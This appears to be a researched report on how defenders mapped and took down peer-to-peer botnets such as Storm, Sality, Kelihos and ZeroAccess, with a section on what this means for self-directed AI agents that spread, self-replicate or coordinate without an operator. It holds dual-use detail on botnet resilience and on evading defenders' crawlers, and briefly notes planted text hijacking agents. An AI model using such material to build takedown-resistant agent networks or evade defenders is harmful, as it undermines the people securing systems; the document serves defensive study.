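# How peer-to-peer botnets were taken down, and what this implies for self-directed AI agents

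## Peer-to-peer botnets, AI agents and the search for a chokepoint

A botnet is a group of computers, called bots, infected with software that lets an operator control them. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal banking passwords, and flood websites with traffic until they fail (a distributed denial-of-service attack). In the older design, which is still common, the bots fetch their orders from a command server, and defenders can disable the botnet by seizing that server. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass orders to one another, so there is no command server to seize. Defenders still disrupted several of these botnets, including Storm (first seen in 2007), ZeroAccess (2009), Kelihos (2010) and Gameover ZeuS (2011). Their methods are relevant to AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that choose their own next steps. A network of such agents might have neither a command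 server nor an operator giving orders. To stop either kind of network, defenders would like to find a chokepoint, a single thing whose removal disables all or most of the network.

### Botnets with a command server

Early bots received commands through Internet Relay Chat, a system of text chat rooms. The operator set up a chat server, and the bots joined a room on it and carried out the commands posted there. Other operators used ordinary web servers, which their bots checked at intervals for new commands. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes how defenders responded to both methods. Defenders capture a copy of the bot software, use the connection details inside it to join the botnet posing as a bot, and so identify the central server, which law enforcement can then take offline.

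A Dutch case from 2026 shows that a very large botnet can depend on relatively few servers. Police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre traced a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices to 200 servers, all in the Netherlands, or one server for every 85,000 devices. The police seized several of the servers, and the hosting provider took the botnet offline (NCSC, 2026). According to Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026), the malware is still on all the devices, and a new operator could enrol them again. This conclusion rests more on how the takedown worked than on measurement, since taking a server offline stops devices from fetching orders from it but doesn't remove their malware.

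Zeus, a family of password-stealing malware, appeared in 2007 and at first relied on central command servers, which security researchers learned to track and block routinely. A peer-to-peer variant followed in September 2011. In *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues describe it as an apparent attempt to withstand these countermeasures.

### Orders passed from bot to bot

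Every bot in a peer-to-peer botnet stores a peer list, the addresses of other bots that it contacts. The malware comes with an initial set of addresses, and the bot keeps its list current by checking whether its peers still respond and by exchanging addresses with them. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013), the most thorough comparison of such networks, analyzed twelve variants of peer-to-peer botnet. The interval between contacts ranged from 30 seconds in Waledac to 40 minutes in Sality.

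A home router normally blocks connections that no computer behind it has requested, so a bot behind one can contact other bots but they cannot contact it. Such a bot is called a non-routable peer, while one that accepts outside connections is a routable peer. Rossow and colleagues counted the bots in botnets by crawling, which means asking each known bot for its peer list and then asking the bots on that list. In the botnets they crawled, 60 to 87 percent of the addresses belonged to machines behind routers, proxies or firewalls. The routable minority carries traffic for the other bots.

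Orders can spread through the network in a structured way or by gossip. In a structured network, such as Storm, the bots maintain a distributed hash table, a lookup table split among many machines so that each holds a small part and any of them can work out where a given entry should be. The operator stores an order under an agreed entry, and the bots look it up. In a gossip network, each bot exchanges news with the peers on its list until the news has reached every bot. All the botnets active when Rossow and colleagues wrote used gossip, which mattered to defenders because much of the academic work on countermeasures assumed a hash table.

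Botnets also differ in which bot starts the exchange. A bot can push an order by sending it to peers unasked, or pull one by asking a peer whether there is anything new. Of the eight families in the comparison, six pulled their orders, one pushed them and Zeus did both.

### The botnet as a graph

Rossow and colleagues model a peer-to-peer botnet as a directed graph, G = (V, E). V is the set of bots. E is a set of ordered pairs, or edges, and it contains the pair (v, u) whenever bot v has the address of bot u in its peer list. The peer list of v is then the set of edges that start at v:

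E_v = {(v, u) ∈ E}

A bot's out-degree is the number of edges that start at it, and its in-degree is the number that end at it, which is how many other bots list it. Each peer in V is either routable, non-routable, or unreachable. Unreachable peers include computers that are switched off but still appear in another bot's list.

An example botnet has five bots. Bots 1, 2 and 3 are routable, while 4 and 5 are behind home routers. An arrow from one bot to another means that the first has the second in its peer list.

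```
4 --------+
|         |
v         v
1 <-----> 2 <-----> 3 <------ 5
```

The edge set is E = {(1,2), (2,1), (2,3), (3,2), (4,1), (4,2), (5,3)}. Bot 2 has an in-degree of three, and bots 4 and 5 have an in-degree of zero.

Suppose the operator gives bot 1 a new order. If the bots pull, bots 2 and 4 collect the order when they next contact bot 1, bot 3 gets it from bot 2, and bot 5 gets it from bot 3. If they only push, bot 1 sends it to bot 2 and bot 2 sends it to bot 3. Bots 4 and 5 never receive it because no bot lists them, and their routers would block an unrequested message anyway. This is probably one reason pulling was the usual choice.

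The same drawing explains why these botnets are hard to count. A crawl that starts at bot 1 finds 2, then 3, and then nothing new, so it misses two bots out of five. A sensor, a defender's machine placed in peer lists so that bots contact it, does better. Once 1, 2 and 3 list the sensor, they pass its address on to 4 and 5, which then make contact themselves. On a single day in November 2012 Rossow and colleagues found 22,351 addresses by crawling one version of Sality and 912,090 with a sensor. (Internet addresses are an imperfect count of machines, since a home connection may change its address within the day, but that alone would hardly produce a factor of forty.)

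In this model, defenders disrupt a botnet by changing E. If they delete the two edges between 2 and 3, the graph splits into two parts, and an order given to bot 1 never reaches 3 or 5. Rossow and colleagues call this partitioning. They generally prefer a sinkhole, a defender's machine to which bots are diverted so that they no longer reach the operator. If S is the sinkhole and the only working address in every peer list, the remaining edges are (1,S), (2,S), (3,S), (4,S) and (5,S). The defender has then created a chokepoint in a network that had none, and controls it. The sinkhole also logs infected machines, and internet providers can use the log to warn their customers.

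### Two weaknesses that every such network shares

Rossow and colleagues argue that outsiders can edit bots' peer lists because of two properties that every peer-to-peer botnet must have. First, the bots must cooperate, since a bot that ignored messages from other machines would receive no orders and relay none. Second, the bots cannot authenticate one another, because doing so securely would involve a central trusted authority, which fits badly with a network that organises itself while machines come and go. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus gained up to 25,000 new infections a day. An operator who vouched for each new bot would have to stay reachable by all of them, and would become the kind of central point the design is meant to avoid.

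Every botnet active in late 2012 used command signing, which attaches a signature to each order so that bots can reject orders the operator did not issue. This kept defenders from telling the bots to uninstall themselves, but defenders could still join the network because a signature on an order does not authenticate the machine that relays it. Encrypting the traffic gave little protection, since researchers could extract the keys and the encryption method from a captured copy of the malware.

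Sality was the hardest test of the argument because its bots scored their peers by whether they answered correctly, and shared only addresses with high scores. Rossow and colleagues earned high scores for their own sinkholes but struggled to dislodge the genuine peers, and judged the design "extremely resilient to sinkholing". It held for another thirteen years, until 31 August 2026, when the security company CrowdStrike and law enforcement agencies in several countries cut the bots off from the operator by invalidating the genuine entries in their peer lists and inserting sinkholes. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) attributes the success to the lack of authentication, which meant that bots accepted any publicly reachable machine that answered in the right format as a peer. Scoring peers by their behaviour cannot replace verifying their identity when defenders can earn high scores too.

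The example is limited because the account is CrowdStrike's own and the botnet had apparently shrunk. CrowdStrike reports just over 15,000 infected machines, while *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) gives a figure of more than 11 million devices over Sality's whole history. The weakness was real and permanent, but it took a long time for anyone to use it to take the botnet down.

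### Server, channel and operator

The phrase "no central server" conflates the server, the channel that carries orders, and the operator who issues them. Defenders who can't target one of these may still be able to target the others.

In March 2026 American authorities seized domains and virtual servers behind four botnets with more than three million devices between them, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. Such networks depend on someone to keep deciding what they should do next. Court documents cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026) allege that one of the four, Aisuru, issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

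Operators can send commands through services they don't control. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, could receive orders through a blockchain, the public hash table of the file-sharing system BitTorrent, Google Calendar, and rented servers. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, disrupted all four channels at the same time in May 2026. With Sality, defenders cut the channel but apparently didn't reach the operator; Kapko notes that officials named nobody.

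Going peer-to-peer removes only the central server. Orders still have to pass from bot to bot, and someone still has to write them and, if the botnet signs its commands, hold the key. Five of the eight families that Rossow and colleagues compared (Kelihos, Miner, Storm, Waledac and Zeus) were hybrids that still used central machines for some purpose, such as collecting stolen data. Holz and colleagues found that Storm's bots used their hash table only to find the control machines that sent the actual orders.

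Stone-Gross (2012) wrote in *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* that the new version of Zeus removed the central infrastructure that had distributed updates and gathered stolen information. The later comparison, which he co-authored, is more exact about the stolen data, which travelled through a changing set of relay bots to collection points outside the peer network.

These leftover servers were rarely a chokepoint, because an operator who lost one could use the peer network to point the bots to another. But even Sality, which the comparison lists as purely peer-to-peer, gave its bots lists of web addresses to download more malware from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that authorities in four countries acted against Sality-linked domains alongside the attack on the peer lists.

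### What changes when the machines decide for themselves

An AI agent has three parts. The first is the model, a large file of numbers called weights, which is used to turn text describing the situation into text proposing what to do. The second is the program around the model, which carries out the proposal, for example by running a command or opening a web page, then feeds the result back to the model to get the next step. The third is the hardware that runs the model, which for capable models usually means specialised processors with a lot of memory.

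These parts can be in different places. Many agents consist of a small program on one computer that sends every request to a model on a company's servers. The company can refuse a request, limit the rate or close the account, so the agent has something like a command server, even though the company doesn't operate the agent and may not know what it is doing. Other agents run an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, on hardware they can reach directly. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a self-spreading program that runs on the computing power of the machines it infects. It needs no commercial AI platform, so no such platform can stop it by refusing requests or limiting their rate.

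A self-directed agent is an AI model with tools that chooses its own next steps and needs no orders from an operator. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an extreme version that would earn the money for its own upkeep without human involvement, and calls it a near-term possibility. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Either kind can be self-directed. For a takedown, an agent's origin matters less than whether anyone still sends it orders. If a person releases such an agent and never contacts it again, defenders have no orders to intercept.

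The botnet takedowns cut the connections between infected machines but left the machines infected. That was mostly enough, because a bot can't take on new work without orders. Self-directed agents cut off from one another could each still decide what to do next. They would lose the benefits of working together, such as shared discoveries or a division of labour, and isolation might still cripple them if they depended heavily on those benefits. If they didn't, it is unclear whether cutting the connections would achieve much.

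There is little observational evidence so far. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) discusses an intrusion disclosed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the command channel moved itself between public services across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The review finds that such self-running coordination has the thinnest literature of the five kinds of AI-enabled attack it covers, and that this literature is mostly preliminary incident reports and proposed designs.

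## Joining the network and overwriting its commands: Storm

Storm spread by email. The earliest message Holz and colleagues found, dated 29 December 2006, offered New Year's wishes and had the malware attached. Later messages were disguised as greeting cards or news, and a subject line about a windstorm that crossed Europe in January 2007 gave the botnet its name. The infected computers sent spam and took part in denial-of-service attacks. For a time, Storm produced more than a tenth of the spam that reached the researchers' monitoring addresses.

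Defenders already knew how to join an ordinary botnet in disguise and look for its command server. Holz and colleagues wanted to know how well the same approach would work on a botnet without one. Joining proved practical, and it became the first step in later takedowns too, because defenders have to take part in a peer-to-peer network before they can map or interfere with it.

### Getting inside

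The researchers first needed a copy of the malware. They ran email addresses that existed only to attract spam and received an average of about 8,500 messages a day. Automated browsers followed the links in Storm's messages until a malicious website infected one of the browsers. The copy came with a configuration file that listed the identifiers and internet addresses of other bots. A newly installed bot uses this list to make its first contacts, and the researchers could do the same.

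They then wrote their own program that exchanged messages in Storm's format and joined the network as a peer. Leder, Werner and Martini argue in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures* that defenders can always do this, because the malware has to contain whatever a new machine needs to join.

Storm's bots at first used Overnet, a file-sharing network that still had ordinary users although its software had been officially discontinued in early 2006. In October 2007 newer versions of Storm moved to a private copy of Overnet, which the researchers named Stormnet. Its messages were the same but scrambled with a fixed key. The key did little to keep the researchers out, and the move made their counts more accurate, since every machine on Stormnet was either a bot or run by someone studying bots.

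After joining the network, the researchers could crawl all of it in 20 to 40 seconds. They also added about 16.8 million fake peers, all simulated on one computer, and recorded what bots published and searched for when they contacted these peers.

### Thirty-two search keys a day

Overnet is a distributed hash table. Each peer has a random 128-bit identifier, each entry in the table is filed under a key of the same length, and the distance between two of these numbers a and b is

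d(a, b) = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. With four bits instead of 128, the distance between 1011 and 0111 is 1100. To look up a key, a peer asks the peers it knows whose identifiers are closest to that key. They reply with the addresses of peers that are closer still, and the search continues until it finds no closer peers.

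Storm's bots had to find the operator's messages without prior contact. Each message was stored under a search key computed by a function f(d, r), where d is the date and r is a random whole number from 0 to 31. Each bot picked a value of r, computed the key and searched for it. There were 32 possible keys a day, with no overlap between days, and the operator could publish messages under them in advance. The malware set each computer's clock from public time servers so that all the bots used the same date.

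A bot looking up the key found a made-up file name containing two numbers. It apparently used these to work out the address of a control machine, which it then contacted for orders. On Stormnet, the useful information seems to have been just the address of whoever had published the entry.

Holz and colleagues found the keys in two ways. One was to take the malware apart and read the function f, but they would have to do this again whenever the operator changed f. The other was to run the bot on an isolated computer, note which key it searched for, restore the computer to a clean state and run the bot again. This method didn't require them to understand f. Since r is random, each run could reveal a new key. If all 32 values of r are equally likely, seeing them all takes about 130 runs on average, and a single computer was enough to collect the full set every day.

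They could also set that computer's clock forward by n days and collect the keys for day d + n. Anyone with a copy of the bot could therefore find out in advance which keys Storm's bots would search for.

Overnet let any peer publish under any key, and the bots didn't check who had published the entries they found. A defender who knew which keys the bots would search for could therefore publish false entries under them.

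### Eclipse and pollution

Holz and colleagues tried two ways of using the keys to separate the bots from their control machines. One was an eclipse attack, in which defenders create fake peers whose identifiers are closer to a key than those of any real peer, so that searches for the key end at the fakes. Similar experiments had succeeded on Kad, a related file-sharing network. The attack failed on Overnet and Stormnet because these networks store each entry on twenty peers that can be anywhere in the identifier space, so surrounding the key with fakes still left copies of the real entry elsewhere.

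Their other method, pollution, was to publish a very large number of false entries under the same key. About every five seconds, they sent entries to about 2,200 peers whose identifiers began with the same four bits as the key, and about 400 accepted them. A normal search ends once it has enough results, so the false entries close to the key would end it before it reached the real ones further away.

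To measure the effect, the researchers polluted one of Storm's keys from one computer and searched for it from another on a different network. Storm's real entries nearly disappeared from the search results within minutes and returned when the attack stopped. When the researchers asked every peer in the network for the key during the attack, they still found Storm's entries. Pollution had made the entries hard to find but had not overwritten them, although it is sometimes described that way.

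Holz and colleagues concluded that polluting all of Storm's keys would disrupt the botnet. That is reasonable, but they had measured the effect on only one key, using an open-source search program rather than Storm's own bots. They didn't report a fall in spam or show that bots had lost contact with their control machines. To pollute all the keys, defenders would also have had to flood far more than 32 of them, for as long as they wanted the effect to last. Many versions of Storm were in circulation, and the researchers saw Storm entries under roughly 1,000 keys a day on Overnet.

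Holz and colleagues reported in 2008 that an eclipse attack could not be used against Storm, and Dark Reading (2008) also reported that eclipsing had failed and pollution had worked. The later survey by Rossow and colleagues mistakenly credits Holz and colleagues with an eclipse attack that effectively prevented bots from connecting to their servers. This error makes the result look stronger than it was, because a successful eclipse would have put defenders in control of the places where bots looked for instructions, while pollution only made the operator's entries hard to find.

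*Sybil attacks as a mitigation strategy against the Storm botnet* (Davis, Fernandez and colleagues, 2008) studied a third approach, in which defenders fill the bots' peer lists with fake peers. The fake peers have to keep answering messages or the bots will drop them, so this takes more work than publishing false entries. The researchers tested the method only in simulation, but it is similar to the peer-list poisoning that defenders later used against Kelihos.

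### What ended Storm

Storm sent its last spam on 18 September 2008, about five months after Holz and colleagues published their results. There is no evidence that pollution contributed to this. Stewart (2009), who led malware research at the security company SecureWorks, wrote that several researchers had found ways to disrupt Storm, but that it was never fully possible to take over the entire botnet at once. He attributed much of Storm's decline to Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which removed it from hundreds of thousands of computers at a time. The operators then apparently abandoned what was left.

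The operators may have had another reason to stop. Three of Storm's four control servers were at Atrivo, a Californian internet provider with many criminal customers, and the fourth was in Ukraine, according to Krebs (2008), excerpted in *The end of Storm*. During September, the companies that connected Atrivo to the rest of the internet dropped it one after another, the last of them three days after Storm's final spam run. That last disconnection came too late to be the cause, but the earlier ones could have prompted the operators to leave. At least 30,000 computers were still infected, and Stewart told Krebs that it was impossible to tell whether the shutdown had disrupted Storm or its creators had decided to move on.

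Four servers at two companies is very few for a botnet reputed to have no centre. *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet* (Dittrich, 2012) argues that Storm used its peer-to-peer network to hide its central servers, and that many researchers and journalists misunderstood this. Stewart similarly told eWeek that Storm "wasn't even fully P2P" and that shutting down the master controller, if anyone could find it, would stop the botnet temporarily. Storm therefore had a chokepoint, but the peer network would probably have let the operators replace a lost server.

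Storm's apparent descendants differed in whether they kept its peer-to-peer design. Waledac, which appeared in December 2008, looked to Stewart like a complete rewrite of Storm that kept that design. In April 2010 researchers examined another program that closely resembled Storm and used the same name for its configuration file. *A Breeze of Storm* (Leder, 2010) reported that this program had no peer list and fetched its orders over the web.

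### Sending the bots a program to run

In *Stormfucker*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin on 29 December 2008, Wicherski, Werner and colleagues showed that outsiders could redirect Storm's bots as well as interrupt their communications. Their program joined the network, attracted the searches bots made for control machines, and directed those bots to the researchers' own server.

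The bots obeyed that server because Storm didn't require control machines to prove their identity to bots, although a bot had to answer a simple challenge before a control machine would deal with it. According to Heise Security (2009), excerpted in *The end of Storm?*, the researchers could tell bots in their laboratory to download and run a program, and they wrote a removal program for this purpose. Planted text can hijack an AI agent in a loosely similar way, since in both cases a machine follows instructions without verifying who sent them.

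The team never used the removal program on the live botnet. Virus Bulletin's *Researchers crack into Storm botnet* (2009) reported that the team had tested it only on sealed laboratory networks and that laws against tampering with other people's computers might make it unusable. Under German law, deleting or altering someone else's data without permission carried up to two years in prison. Heise Security pointed out that owners could sue if the clean-up damaged their computers, which was almost certain in some cases, and that the operators might retaliate.

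Two of the demonstrators and a colleague later acknowledged, in *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010), that nobody had tried the removal program on every variant of Windows. The team had also published part of its source code, which didn't work as released, but someone else could complete it and use it to control the bots.

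The researchers left open whether to clean infected computers without asking their owners. In favour, they noted that an infection does more harm the longer it lasts, and that many owners don't know they have one or can't remove it. Antivirus programs have crashed computers too, yet they do good on the whole. Against it, they knew of no self-spreading clean-up program that had done only good, and some infected computers do critical work. Conficker, a worm of the same period, had infected medical equipment in American hospitals, where a crash caused by a repair could hurt patients.

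Leder, Werner and Martini were less neutral. They thought defenders who only dodged or blocked attacks were admitting they were powerless, and they wanted a debate about more offensive methods. Many of their colleagues were wary. Jose Nazario, a security researcher who had studied Storm, told Dark Reading that the subject had been taboo because people didn't want to interfere with other people's computers by injecting commands.

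In Storm's case, waiting probably did little harm by then, because the computers were still infected but apparently nobody was giving them orders. Softpedia (2009) wrote that the remaining 100,000 or so bots still sent a small but significant percentage of the world's spam, which is hard to reconcile with Stewart's date for the last spam run. Stewart had followed the botnet closely, so his account is probably more reliable.

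### How command signing closed this route

Storm's bots would have rejected the researchers' orders if the operator had used command signing. The operator creates two related keys, keeps the private key and puts the public key in every bot. In RSA, the system that all the signing botnets in the table below used, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. To sign an order m, the operator first computes a short digest of it, h(m), and then the signature

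s = h(m)^d mod n

The bot receives an order m and its signature s, and checks that s^e mod n equals the hash h(m). If anyone has changed the order, the check fails. Defenders who take a bot apart will find n and e, which let them verify signatures but not produce them. Producing a signature requires the private exponent d, which is impractical to work out from n and e when n is large enough.

Botnets needed to sign their commands even if they encrypted them. Waledac encrypted its traffic with well-regarded methods but didn't sign its commands, and Leder and colleagues report that they could still manipulate its communications. Rossow and colleagues compared the botnets they studied as follows.

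| Botnet | Appeared | Signature on orders | Could someone resend an old order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nugache | early 2006 | RSA, 4096 bits | yes |
| Storm | around New Year 2007 | none | yes |
| Sality | early 2008 | RSA, 1024 or 2048 bits | no |
| Waledac | December 2008 | none | yes |
| ZeroAccess, version 1 | mid-2009 | RSA, 512 bits | yes |
| Kelihos | late 2010 | RSA, 2048 bits | no |
| Miner | August 2011 | none | yes |
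| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | September 2011 | RSA, 2048 bits | yes |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | early 2012 | RSA, 1024 bits | no |

Nugache signed its commands a year before Storm appeared, so Storm's developers left out a protection that other criminals were already using. Researchers assume that Waledac succeeded Storm and that Kelihos succeeded Waledac. If so, this line of malware adopted signing only in its third generation, Kelihos.

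Three of the botnets that signed their orders (Nugache, Zeus and the first version of ZeroAccess) didn't limit each order to a single use, so a bot would accept an old order if someone sent it again. Defenders could resend the operator's old orders but couldn't write new ones. They could have made the bots remove themselves only by resending a removal order that the operator had already signed.

Pollution also didn't work against the later botnets, because they used gossip and had no hash table to flood. Defenders could still join as peers to find out which computers belonged to a botnet.

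### Counting the bots

Storm was easy to crawl because about three quarters of the peers on Overnet accepted outside connections. Most peers in the later botnets did not, which gave sensors an advantage over crawlers. To measure this, Rossow and colleagues placed sensors in seven botnets, waited three weeks for the sensors' addresses to spread through the bots' peer lists, and then compared the sensors with crawlers over the same 24 hours in November 2012. The table shows four of the seven, including the ZeroAccess network in which the sensor recorded the most addresses.

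| Botnet | Addresses found by crawling | Of these, answered the crawler | Addresses seen by the sensor | Sensor total divided by crawl total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 40.8 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 45.3 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 (one of four networks) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

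The size of the gap depends on which peers the bots list. Sality's bots list only routable peers and give out one address per request, so a crawler rarely learns of a bot behind a home router. ZeroAccess doesn't filter its lists, so a crawler will find many non-routable peers in them, but it can't check whether they exist, and some of the addresses were plainly invalid.

A sensor can check the bots that contact it, because a bot that makes contact first has usually opened its router to a reply. When the ZeroAccess sensor requested peer lists from the machines that contacted it, 98 percent answered. Sensors still miss some bots. The Zeus sensor detected only 87 percent of the peers that had answered the crawler.

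These figures count addresses, not machines. The difference can be measured for Zeus because each bot derives a permanent identifier from the computer's name and a label on its hard disk. Over 24 hours the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers. Nearly a fifth of the bots used more than one address in a day. Most of these stayed within one large block of addresses, which suggests that their internet provider had assigned them a new one. The rest moved between networks, as a laptop does when its owner takes it to work. Counting addresses can also miss machines, because several infected computers behind one router share a single address.

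The error grows over longer periods. During October 2007, Holz and colleagues recorded 1,777,886 addresses on Overnet but only 426,511 identifiers. Their crawls between October 2007 and February 2008 never found more than about 80,000 peers online at once, and many of those were ordinary file sharers. Between 5,000 and 6,000 peers a day were certainly Storm bots, because they published its characteristic file names. News reports that Storm had millions of bots may have been based on counts of addresses. The lowest figure is certainly too low, though, because it leaves out bots on computers that were switched off or behind routers.

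Researchers measuring Storm were also counting one another's fake peers. Holz and colleagues had to remove from their count groups of fake peers that they traced to the University of California, San Diego, and to Georgia Tech, among other places.

### Botnets that resist counting

Operators had reason to obstruct this work because defenders used the results to plan takedowns and warn the owners of infected computers. Andriesse, Rossow and Bos (2015), in *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, found some form of obstruction in every major peer-to-peer botnet since 2007. The most common form was to limit what a single request could reveal. Zeus bots also stopped answering any address that sent requests too quickly. Zeus's operators distributed lists of addresses to block, and they and Storm's operators launched denial-of-service attacks on people who interfered with their botnets.

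ZeroAccess's peer lists often contained unused addresses, possibly by accident. If an operator deliberately filled the lists with the addresses of healthy computers, internet providers would warn the wrong customers, and defenders might aim a takedown at those computers. Andriesse and colleagues hadn't seen this on a large scale.

They also tested how easily a botnet's operator could spot the people counting its bots. Before the takedown of Gameover Zeus, they placed 512 sensors in its network and 64 in Sality's, and looked for peers that didn't behave like bots. They found 21 crawlers in Zeus and 11 in Sality, belonging to security companies, universities and emergency response teams. In Zeus they also found sensors run by ten organisations. All of these crawlers and sensors had flaws that gave them away. Many crawlers requested peer lists repeatedly but never sent the other messages a bot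 would send, and a few used an identifier that spelled out the name of the company or person running them.

A crawler that avoids such mistakes can still be detected, because it has to contact far more bots than any real bot would. Andriesse and colleagues built a detector based on this and tested it on the traffic of 18 crawlers active in Zeus. It caught all 18 without a false alarm. They then simulated crawlers that contacted only a fraction of the bots, and ran restricted crawls of both botnets to see how much coverage a crawler would lose this way.

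| Share of bots the crawler contacts | Zeus crawlers detected | Zeus coverage, compared with a full crawl | Sality coverage, compared with a full crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 in 4 | 89% | 52% | 74% |
| 1 in 16 | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 1 in 32 | 0% | 2% | 16% |

In Zeus, a crawler that escaped detection found almost nothing. Defenders with enough addresses can avoid this problem by splitting the crawl among many addresses in different parts of the internet. The researchers designed the detector themselves, so the results indicate what an operator could have done and are not evidence that any operator was doing it.

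Sensors are harder to expose. They stand out only because many bots list them, and hundreds of apparently genuine Zeus bots were just as popular. An operator can't easily forbid such popularity, for a reason that follows from the graph model of a botnet. Every entry in a peer list adds one to the out-degree of the bot that holds it and one to the in-degree of the bot it names, so the two totals must be equal:

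Σ deg⁺(v) = Σ deg⁻(v) = |E|

Here deg⁺(v) is the out-degree of bot v, deg⁻(v) is its in-degree and |E| is the number of edges. A strict limit on how many bots may list any one peer would therefore also limit the total number of entries the bots could hold, and with fewer entries the network splits into disconnected parts more easily when machines go offline.

A sensor that only waits for contact records which bots exist, but not which bots are in each other's peer lists. Defenders need those lists to decide which entries to replace, so they have to go back to crawling, which carries the same risk that the operator will notice.

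## Rewriting the bots' peer lists: Kelihos and ZeroAccess

Once defenders have crawled a botnet to learn which bots list which others, they can change those lists, a technique called peer-list poisoning. It works even on botnets that sign their commands, because the signatures don't cover the peer lists. Defenders used it successfully against Kelihos, which mainly sent spam, four times between 2011 and 2017. In 2013 the security company Symantec used it against part of ZeroAccess, a larger botnet that earned money from fake ad clicks.

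### The three steps

Rossow and colleagues divide the procedure into three steps. Defenders first announce the sinkhole by getting its address into as many peer lists as possible. They then cut the bots' links to one another by overwriting the other useful entries in those lists. Finally, they keep the bots from using a fallback channel, either by disabling the channel or by making sure the bots never have a reason to try it.

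The goal can be written in the graph notation used earlier. V_r is the set of routable bots, V_n the set of non-routable bots, S the set of sinkholes and E the set of peer-list entries. A botnet is fully sinkholed when two conditions hold for every bot v in V_r ∪ V_n:

(v, s) ∈ E for at least one s ∈ S

if (v, u) ∈ E and u ∉ S, then u ∉ V_r

In words, every live bot knows a sinkhole and no other routable peer. Its list may still contain other addresses if the bot can't reach anyone through them, so defenders can fill the list with addresses where nothing answers, which is often easier than emptying it. The formula describes the lists at one moment and leaves out the fallback channel. A bot that reaches its operator through that channel can get a fresh list, and then the second condition fails.

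The difficulty of the first two steps depends mostly on the rule a bot follows when it adds addresses to its list. Rossow and colleagues reverse-engineered the malware to find these rules, and tested prototype attacks on the botnets that were still running. The table shows five of the variants they compared, including Miner, a botnet that mined bitcoins.

| Botnet | Which entries a sinkhole can replace | Entries that one exchange can destroy | Fallback channel |
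|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | the less recent ones | all | domain names that lead to infected machines |
| ZeroAccess, version 1 | the less recent ones | all | none |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | the less recent ones | 16 | none |
| Sality | those with low scores | 1 per address | none |
| Miner | none, since bots only add to the list | none | central server |

### Why defenders prefer a sinkhole to a split

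An operator who finds a sinkhole can attack it to win the bots back. The alternative, splitting the network into disconnected parts, avoids this risk because it leaves the operator nothing to attack.

Rossow and colleagues treat splitting a botnet as a last resort. A sinkhole keeps defenders in contact with the bots, but if they cut a bot off from all its peers, they usually lose contact with it too and can't correct a mistake or try something else later.

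Split botnets also tend to reconnect. The researchers tested this by isolating single bots in live botnets. Routable bots recovered quickly because other bots still had their addresses, contacted them and supplied new peer-list entries. Non-routable bots could stay isolated indefinitely unless a fallback channel reconnected them. A split would therefore last only if defenders isolated practically every routable bot.

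Fallback channels are another reason to prefer a sinkhole to a split, at least for a botnet like Kelihos. Its bots tried their fallback channel when none of their peers answered, as happens after a split. A sinkhole that answers the bots keeps them from trying that channel.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to keep the sinkhole running. Kaspersky, a Russian security company that took part in the first two Kelihos operations, acknowledged that it could not do this forever and that only cleaning the infected computers would solve the problem.

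### How poison spread through Kelihos

Kelihos had three layers. The operator's command servers were at the top, usually with six addresses that Kaspersky thought belonged to only three machines. Routable bots in the middle forwarded requests and orders, and non-routable bots at the bottom sent the spam. Bots requested work from the command servers only through routable bots.

In 2011 each bot stored up to 500 addresses. When it contacted a routable bot, the two exchanged up to 250 entries each, favouring the most recently active ones. This preference helped in a network where computers were constantly being switched on and off, since recent addresses were the most likely to work, but it also let a defender displace genuine entries by supplying recent-looking ones. A bot also accepted unsolicited lists, and a single such list could replace all its existing entries at once.

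Defenders could send lists only to the routable bots, but that was enough to reach the rest. FBI agent Peterson (2017) estimated in *Application for a Search Warrant* that about 10 percent of the bots were routable and the other 90 percent regularly checked in with them. According to Rossow and colleagues, bots contacted their peers every ten minutes. A non-routable bot that checked in with a poisoned peer received the false entries along with its update.

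### Two sinkholings and a quick recovery

In September 2011 Kaspersky began spreading the address of its sinkhole through Kelihos. That address soon became the most common in the botnet, and about 3,000 machines were contacting the sinkhole every minute. Within days Kaspersky had counted 49,007 internet addresses. Microsoft had estimated that the botnet had up to 41,000 bots (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Crushes Another Botnet*), so the operation probably reached most of it.

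Kaspersky also replaced the bots' list of command servers with a false one, so that they couldn't request orders. It is unclear why the bots accepted this list. Kaspersky's *Botnet Shutdown Success Story*, which describes the next operation, says that the operator signed parts of a message, including the command servers' addresses. Neither of the company's announcements explains how the false list passed the signature check.

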